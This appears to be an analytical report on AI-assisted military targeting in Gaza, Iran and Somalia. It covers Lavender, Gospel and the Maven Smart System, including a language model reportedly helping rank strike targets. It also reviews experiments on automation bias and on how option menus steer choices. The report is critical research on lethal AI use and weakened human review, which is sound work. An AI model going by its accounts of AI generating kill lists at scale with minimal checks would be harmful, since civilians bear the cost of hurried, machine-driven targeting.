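Commanders had also changed their choice of bombs in the past without AI. In 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, who led Hamas's armed wing. It killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, and caused an uproar in Israel. The following year the air force used a quarter-ton bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders to spare the other people in the building, and the leaders escaped. Officers who remember the second attack have a military reason to choose the larger bomb, whether or not AI produced the target.

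Commanders had decided that they could attack men at home, but the software pushed toward greater harm by making the family home, where relatives were also likely to be, the easiest place to find them. The surveillance system could link every person in Gaza to a house. "The system is built to look for them in these situations," said A., another of the officers. He said the army bombed homes as a first option, and the sources agreed that there was usually no military activity in the homes. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families.

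Incentives and feelings both favored using the systems. A source in the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He also said of the killing, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

The officers disagree about how long the worst period lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Yet the army gave general approval to Lavender's list only about two weeks into the war, and another source said it began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks after that. A. said the high limits applied for most of his service. If E. is right, officers used Lavender almost without checks for only a very short time. The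 army had struck only 15,000 targets of all kinds by 10 November, so it can hardly have bombed most of the 37,000 people by then.

The testimony as a whole indicates that commanders were responsible for most of the damage each strike did, because they set the limits and chose the bombs. Software increased the number of strikes they could carry out, which multiplied that damage. Steven Feldstein, who studies AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told Dwoskin that the lower standard and the added speed together produced a higher death count than people had previously imagined. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that the technology was a problem, but that how the army used it depended on "human decisions".

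The IDF says its tools have "minimised collateral damage" and made human work more accurate. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that finding enemy forces faster makes for a shorter war with fewer casualties, though the war had lasted 14 months when the Post published his argument. Better tools could well reduce the deaths in a given strike, but an army that halves the deaths per strike and triples the number of strikes kills 50% more people. The daily average in the table roughly tripled between 2021 and 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy.

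### Later evidence and newer systems

RUSI also warned in 2024 that nobody could fully verify the claims unless the IDF gave access to its systems. Little new evidence on human checks had emerged by May 2026, when Kahn and colleagues still relied on the Post's December 2024 article to correct the first reports. According to Dwoskin, South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague includes the question of whether software made crucial decisions about bombing targets.

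Unit 8200 has built a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, and trained it on Palestinian text and speech, according to a March 2025 Guardian report that Noon Post relays. An analyst could reportedly ask it who had spoken angrily about the army around Hebron in the past week. Noon Post infers that people could be arrested or killed for what they say, but the reported functions do not prove this. A model that picks out anger could still add names for reasons that have little to do with membership of an armed group.

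Haaretz reported in 2026, based on internal IDF documents, that Israeli drones over Gaza carried software called Server in the Sky. The onboard software detects and classifies targets, then determines whether to send the information to commanders or troops.

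## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war

The nearest American equivalent to Gospel and Lavender is the Maven Smart System, which United States forces used in the air campaign that they and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven covers more of the targeting cycle than either Israeli system reportedly does. It can detect an object in a satellite image and propose an aircraft and bomb to strike it. Outsiders know less about how American officers used it, because the public record consists mainly of official totals, demonstrations and remarks by former commanders.

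### From drone footage to strike options

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video coming from drones. Newsmax reported in April 2026 that they were searching it frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment. Maven's first programs used computer vision, in which software learns to recognise types of object from labelled pictures. Google worked on the project, but more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company then let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

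Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Project Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. It draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System combined drone, radar, satellite and text feeds in a single display. On its map, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An officer can add a detection to a target list, where the system ranks it and people can approve, reject or reorder it. The system also identifies suitable weapons nearby, calculates how long they would take to arrive, and gives the commander strike options. Once a person approves an option, Maven can send the order to the unit that will fire.

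Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has publicly described a component that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to which targets. His description shows that the function exists, but not how good its recommendations are or whether planners followed them over Iran. The Pentagon has not published the scoring rule behind Maven's rankings, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight, if any, it gives to civilian deaths.

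### The language model inside Maven

Anthropic's large language model Claude was part of Maven when the war began, but accounts differ on what the model did. Newsmax describes it as the layer that let people work with Maven in ordinary language. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan calls it "an additional reasoning layer". The Washington Post reported that Maven, running on Claude, suggested, located and prioritised targets.

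An officer might ask for all fuel sites that aircraft already in the air could reach within an hour. If a model only translates the question into a database search, it can still misread the question and leave out a site, but the database and the ranking formula find and order the sites. A model that instead weighs intelligence reports and ranks the sites itself directly influences what the officer sees first.

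Claude's presence in Maven is well established, but its role in choosing any particular target in Iran rests only on reports. Stanley has confirmed in a sworn declaration that American forces used AI to carry out strikes on Iran, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, but the figures quoted from the declaration do not separate Claude from Maven's other software. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed. By April, the Pentagon was preparing to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

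### Twenty people and 2,000

The best-known claim for Maven is that by 2022 it let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which first experimented with the system in August 2020. That test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 Maven had become central to the corps's targeting. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command held licences for it by early 2026.

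The comparison is about labour and does not show whether the 20 made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000. It also does not fully apply to Iran, because the corps mainly directs artillery and missiles, whereas planning an air campaign mostly concerns aircraft, crews and tankers, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe as significantly more complex. They present a similar saving in air planning as something new software could achieve, not something Maven had already achieved.

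They also point out that faster targeting makes artillery units run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too. If software removes the delay in finding targets, the supply of weapons may become the limit on the number of strikes.

### The pace of the campaign

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax. The other published totals fit that range fairly well.

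| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | The Washington Institute |
| A period of 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 | Task & Purpose |
| First 29 days | over 11,000 | 379 | Axios |
| First 38 days | over 13,000 | 342 | The Washington Institute |

In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month. This is probably a loose rounding of the 38-day figure, because going from 11,000 on day 29 to 13,000 on day 31 would have required 1,000 strikes a day, two or three times the usual rate. O'Connor also attributes the first day's 1,000 targets to the joint American and Israeli attack, while Brennan attributes them to American forces alone.

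The figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours comes from the declaration by Stanley, who credits AI with helping to send "over 2,000 munitions" against them. That is about one weapon per target, so a "target" is probably a single building, launcher or vehicle, not a whole base. If so, an airfield with 15 aimpoints could count as 15 targets. This makes the totals hard to compare with those from other wars, in which military staffs may have counted differently.

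Even if these figures are accurate, the Iran campaign was not the fastest of its kind. Israel struck an average of 429 targets a day in Gaza over the first 35 days of that war. Only the first day in Iran stands out, and planners had more time to prepare for that day than for any other.

### An illustration of review time

No public source says how many people checked the targets in Iran. A made-up case gives some sense of the scale. Suppose 20 reviewers share the first day's 1,000 targets and all of them work for 24 hours without a break:

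1,000 targets ÷ 20 reviewers = 50 targets each

24 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 50 targets = 28.8 minutes per target

If each of the 20 reviewers works a 12-hour shift instead, the time per target falls to 14.4 minutes. With 200 reviewers working around the clock, it rises to 4.8 hours. Assuming the campaign's later pace was 400 targets a day, 20 reviewers working around the clock would have 72 minutes for each.

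An average also doesn't show how a reviewer divides time among targets. If ten of 50 targets are difficult and take 90 minutes each, the other 40 get 13.5 minutes each. The reviewer has to decide early which ten to examine for longer, and will not choose a target that seems straightforward because its file is out of date.

Even 13.5 minutes per target is far longer than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer said he spent on each name, and it is within the range of three minutes to five hours that Dwoskin reported for Gospel and Lavender. The pace of the first day therefore does not prove that American reviewers approved targets without scrutiny. A larger staff could have examined every target at length.

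Military staffs had probably examined many of the targets before the war. The United States and Israel had already attacked Iran in June 2025, and staffs keep files on likely targets for years. When a target has been prepared in advance, the reviewer mainly has to confirm that nothing has changed. This takes less time than building a case from nothing, but it requires a recent image and somebody to look at it. Even a thorough file can be wrong if it is old.

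### Final decisions and the measure of success

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote on X on 11 March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours, and sometimes days.

AI can save some of that time without reducing the role of human judgement. Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting intelligence about threats to aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. A half-hour delay in warning a pilot about a missile battery has no benefit, but the same delay before a decision to bomb a building might give somebody time to notice a mistake.

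Retired commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose mostly sided with Cooper. David Deptula, who planned the main air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, would allow AI to support the process of finding and striking targets but not to control it. He wants commanders to keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", which is close to the wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Maven passes that test because a person approves each strike, but the test is less helpful for distinguishing careful approvals from hurried ones.

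Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence, which will lead to mistakes and make it harder for people to meaningfully control what they strike. He gave no figure for the window. He was also concerned that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when one system does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. While a tired analyst may make mistakes in a few files, a fault in the software that merges the intelligence could affect hundreds of targets in the same way, and reviewers looking at them one at a time might not see the pattern.

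Feldstein's main argument is that militaries deploy these systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. He said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had then surprised them. If his description is correct, the systems' scoring rule is closer to expected damage, or to a count of targets, than to any measure of whether the enemy is giving in.

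Cooper replies that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. Yet in July, according to officials cited by Axios, he told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz, which remained effectively blockaded. Iran may well have lost much of its military power but kept enough to close the strait. Cooper's narrow claim would then be compatible with Feldstein's, but attacking the 13,000 targets would not have settled the war.

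Feldstein's claim about what leaders believed is hard to check, because they could have expected victory for other reasons, such as the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Long before AI, leaders also made the mistake of expecting firepower to bring victory. O'Connor recalls that the United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea and Vietnam but did not win either war decisively, and that an American general in Korea complained of running out of targets. Maven may make this mistake more tempting by giving leaders large numbers to announce within a day.

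### Which targets, or only how many

Maven could have increased the number of strikes without changing the kind of target American forces attacked. The first day in Iran seems to fit this description best. If planners had chosen most of that day's targets beforehand, the software's main contribution was to match them with aircraft and missiles quickly enough to hit them all at once. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

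Processing more information can still change which targets are on the list. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had been "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Some of that information presumably pointed to targets that nobody found. Software that reads all of it will add those targets, along with any false ones the information suggests, even if the software doesn't favor one kind of target over another.

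The clearest public example is a 2019 strike in Syria. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and had most of their surveillance trained on the compound. Shabibi, relying on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. Two men died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, and never released the results.

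A person ordered the Barisha strike, so it passes Deptula's test. But without the software, the strike on that vehicle probably wouldn't have happened, because nobody had seen it. The software showed only that a vehicle was there, so the commander had to judge who was in it during a raid.

A later case involved a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, relays a September 2026 CNN report that intelligence produced by AI had led the United States to believe the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the error only after they had moved forces to compel an inspection. The account does not name Maven. If it is accurate, software had given commanders a false target.

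There is no comparable evidence for Iran, since the Pentagon has not published a list of targets showing which ones software found first. Software probably had more influence in the later weeks, as prepared targets ran out and staffs had to look for new ones. The shortage of targets in July suggests that this influence was limited. Israel had avoided a similar shortage in Gaza partly by making every member of Hamas's armed wing a target. American commanders also had fast software but still ran short of targets, perhaps because they did not widen the definition of a target in the same way, or because Iran had hidden the remaining ones.

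### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian deaths from air strikes, has tried to find out what happened to civilians after Maven arrived in an earlier conflict, in Somalia. According to Manson, American special forces at Baledogle Airbase there received Maven's computer vision in December 2017. In a study that Airwars published with the news site The Intercept in November 2026, Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

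| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the remaining 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The increase per strike is less certain and could easily be due to chance. About 1 in 7 of the 64 earlier strikes is only nine strikes, so one or two very deadly or harmless attacks would have changed the earlier rate considerably.

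The study cannot show that Maven caused either increase. It has no comparison group, such as a similar part of Somalia where American forces operated without the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi himself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Any of several other changes at about the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

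The longer record of American air strikes in Somalia also suggests that policy influences their number. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. The number fell by about three quarters under Biden, while Maven was spreading through the American military. Software may have helped make the higher totals possible, but it evidently did not keep the strikes going when the president wanted fewer.

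Civilian casualty counts for Somalia are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations there, a woman and a child killed by an air strike in April 2018. Airwars' minimum count for the two years after Maven's arrival is about 40 times as high. That figure draws on reports that the American military mostly does not accept, and a change in how fully people reported strikes could also have affected the comparison.

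Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version for The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion, which is weaker than the headline suggests. They don't show the benefit that Maven's advocates claim, but Maven could still have made each strike somewhat safer while looser rules made each one more dangerous.

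Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or an AI made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

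Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. Their article includes no reply from the Pentagon, which has the records showing which strikes in Somalia used the software.

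## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Nobody can say what the officers in Gaza or Iran would have chosen without their software. Experiments can help answer that kind of question, because researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Psychologists have done this for decades with students and pilots, but rarely with soldiers. Kahn and colleagues describe their study of West Point cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

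### Accidents in both directions

People have died because crews wrongly trusted or distrusted a machine. In 2003, faults in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) partly blame the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Kahn and colleagues cite the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the plane over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

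That account is probably too simple. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code before it was shot down, but men in the control room reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. They seem to have misread or misreported the screens, which is different from overruling a recommendation.

### The nine-country experiment

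Horowitz and Kahn showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each one was friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants received a second opinion from a supposed team-mate, either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people with a strong background to fall somewhere between. The results roughly match this pattern. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent near the middle of the scale and 16 per cent at the top.

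The curve counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so it measures how much people relied on the algorithm, not how often it misled them. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Participants who were more skilled at the task switched less often on an algorithm's advice. Those who got every practice picture right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. A targeting officer who knows the area well may therefore be harder to mislead than a newcomer, though no one in this experiment was doing a real job.

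### The West Point study

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed it in return for a tiny course bonus. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

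Each participant learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Participants then did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, followed by ten timed identifications, five easier and five harder. The description of the adviser also varied between having "undergone extensive testing and training" and still being tested. In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer was final.

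The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice against the picture.

| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
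| Did not switch when its advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of figures for automation bias differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The adjusted figures cover only rounds with wrong advice. If the algorithm was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 20 errors came from about 258 chances:

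20 ÷ 258 = 7.8%

For the public, the same calculation gives 143 ÷ 796, or 18.0 per cent. Both results are close to the adjusted estimates, so adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI changed little. The adjusted figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the software makes a mistake.

The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. They run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. The cadets also had more opportunities to be misled, since only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to a wrong one. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the public.

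The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 refusals would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes cadets who already had the right answer, saw that the algorithm agreed, and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

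They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that West Point's training does not seem to reduce it. Neither conclusion is reliable if many of the "refusals" were agreements. The near-identical totals could even hide a difference in the cadets' favour. The cadets were more often right at the start, so agreement may account for more of their 44.4 per cent, and they may have turned down good advice less often.

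### What the cadets' result leaves open

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample did, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people. The public clearly leaned the other way. Yet when the researchers compared the two groups statistically, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may explain the gap, such as how West Point selects them or how seriously they take a test involving enemy aircraft.

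Another problem is that the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became part of ordinary student life in between. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but using chatbots that give false answers might still teach people to check an algorithm's advice. Testing young civilians now would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

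The participants were also cadets, about 22 years old, rather than experienced targeting officers. They had only seconds to identify each aircraft, but a wrong answer would kill nobody. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The result is good evidence that automation bias is stronger in some people than in others, but weak evidence of how tired officers would act during an air campaign.

Participants only had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and the picture contained the right answer. Because there was no third answer to overlook, the study could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found such errors among students monitoring a simulated flight. Students with a mostly reliable automatic aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students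 with no aid did. For someone choosing among strike options, the equivalent error is missing a better plan that the system did not show.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has done more to test options drafted by software. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials, software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools, and military crews then work through fictional battles. After the first trial, in April 2025, the Air Force claimed that software had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

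The next two trials produced more detailed figures.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Draft full courses of action |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Plans judged workable | Software "on par" with people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

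The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is the official account of DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trials, was more guarded with reporters, saying that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for use in cloudy weather. An officer in a hurry could easily approve that plan because the target is right and the weapon can reach it, but the sensor may not detect it through cloud.

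Even the gain in speed depends on how it is calculated. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, called the software's recommendations "16-fold faster". Claude's figures imply that the first set of plans arrived 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense got 400 by dividing time by the number of plans. The software is far quicker than a person on all of these measures, so the interesting results are about quality.

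DASH 3 produced the most striking of those results. The official report, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), gives the 97 and 48 per cent figures but does not identify the judges. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. It isn't clear whether the judges knew which plans came from software. If they did, their expectations could have affected the marks.

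Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and gave crews an hour under pressure to solve them. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of documents and work with unclassified substitutes for their normal data. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 per cent score reflects those conditions more than it reflects how American, British and Canadian crews plan ordinary air strikes.

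Before the trial, the company whose software scored 97 per cent had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The crews had no such help. In a war, somebody would have to do that work again whenever the guidance changed. The published comparison also compares the best of several tools with people in general. Without the other tools' scores, outsiders cannot tell whether 97 per cent was typical or a single good result.

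DASH 3 also did not fully test the weakness that Claude had described after DASH 2. Henley reports that the simulation could not properly include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. A plan to fire an infrared weapon into cloud might have passed as valid.

These figures come from the Air Force, not the companies, which makes them more credible than advertising. But the office that ran the trials wants the tools for a system it is developing, so it has an interest in favorable results. Ohlund acknowledged that none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use.

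"Workable" is also a modest standard, which the plan to drop four large bombs on the fuel depot could easily meet. In Henley, Ohlund says the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route, but he does not mention expected civilian deaths.

### More options than anyone can read

The number of plans may matter more than their speed. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War. That works out at some 300 solutions per problem and three minutes in which to consider them:

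180 seconds ÷ 300 solutions = 0.6 seconds each

In the same account, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. A list of 300 plans would contain 90 faulty ones at 70 per cent validity and 30 at 90 per cent. Claude's example suggests that many of the faults would be subtle.

No one can read 300 plans in three minutes, so the ranking matters more than it does on a short list. Collins reports that the DASH tools ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent.

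The Air Force wants to present choices this way. In May 2026 it combined tools from the earlier trials in a larger experiment called MASH. Ohlund explained that battle managers often lack authority over space or cyber operations, so they package options for a general who has it. In Siegel's *In the Seat*, he describes the aim as presenting "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". Host (2026) reported in July, in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, that analysts were still working through the data but Ohlund already saw a significant gain in speed.

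### How a menu can steer a choice

Experiments on civilians show that the way options are presented affects which ones people choose. Bing Pan and colleagues (2007) secretly changed the order of Google's results and tracked where students looked and clicked. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the researchers had moved less relevant ones there. An officer who trusts the software that lists strike options has the same reason as the students to stop reading early.

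Defaults can have a larger effect. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42 per cent when people had to opt in, 82 per cent when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. A targeting screen creates a default if one plan is already selected, or if refusing a plan requires a written reason while accepting it takes one click.

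Numbers can also act as anchors, pulling later estimates towards them. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median answer of 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 gave 45 per cent, although the number was irrelevant to the question. A casualty estimate is meant to be relevant, so an officer who first reads "12 expected deaths" may find it even harder to adjust far enough when new evidence suggests 40.

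Adding an extreme option can change which of the other options people prefer. Itamar Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked one group to choose between two Minolta cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and the group split evenly. A second group chose from the same two cameras and a third at about $470. In that group, 57 per cent chose the middle camera, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive.

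The same thing could happen with options A and B from the scoring model, which carry 12 and 1 expected civilian deaths respectively. Next to B, option A looks like the heavy choice. If the software adds an option D with 40 expected deaths, A becomes the middle option and looks moderate, although A itself has not changed. This could happen even if the software does not favour heavy damage and includes a few very destructive plans only for completeness.

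Neither the West Point study nor the published DASH results tested any of these effects on military planners. The effects may be weaker in planners, who have professional training and legal advice and, unlike people buying cameras, must justify their choices to a commander. Time pressure could make them stronger. A simple, direct test would give two groups of officers the same ten plans in a different order, or add an extreme plan to one group's list, and compare their choices. The question predates AI, since American nuclear planners have for decades prepared menus of attacks for presidents.

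### The options before the killing of Soleimani

People in Washington have suspected the military of using extreme options in this way. After a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor on 27 December 2019, officials gave President Trump a set of possible responses. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that the most extreme was to kill Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's operations abroad. It added that Pentagon officials had often offered presidents improbable options to make others look more acceptable.

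According to the Times, Trump at first chose air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia, as the theory would predict. After protesters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, he chose the extreme option, which stunned senior Pentagon officials. An American drone killed Soleimani on 3 January 2020.

NBC News gave a different reason for the option's inclusion. Its sources said that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier, on condition that Iranian aggression killed an American, and that the military listed it for that reason. If so, the option was a standing plan and nobody meant it as a decoy. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, and no one can know what Trump would have chosen from a shorter list. About a fifth of the people in the camera experiment chose the most expensive camera, which suggests that a staff that adds an extreme plan to make another look reasonable should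 expect somebody to pick it sometimes.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported way to reduce reliance on wrong advice is to make people think before they accept it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

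Everyone in the West Point study answered before seeing the machine's advice, so the study can't show how well answering first works for soldiers. It may also therefore understate how often cadets would follow a wrong answer if they saw the advice first, as people using a targeting list normally do.

Judging first also takes a long time when the task is to draft a plan. Crews in DASH took 16 to 19 minutes to produce their plans, so requiring a full human plan every time would cancel the gain in speed. A commander could instead ask the officer to write down only the aim, the part of the target that matters and how much civilian harm would be too much before opening the list. That would take a minute or two and leave a record to compare with the plan the officer approved.

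Telling people how reliable a system has proved is easier, but the results are mixed. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues report that the young civilians hardly responded to the difference. The cadets' reaction is sensible in real life, but it could not have improved their scores here, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they said about its testing. In another experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) displayed an AI's confidence in each prediction. People became better at deciding which predictions to trust, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

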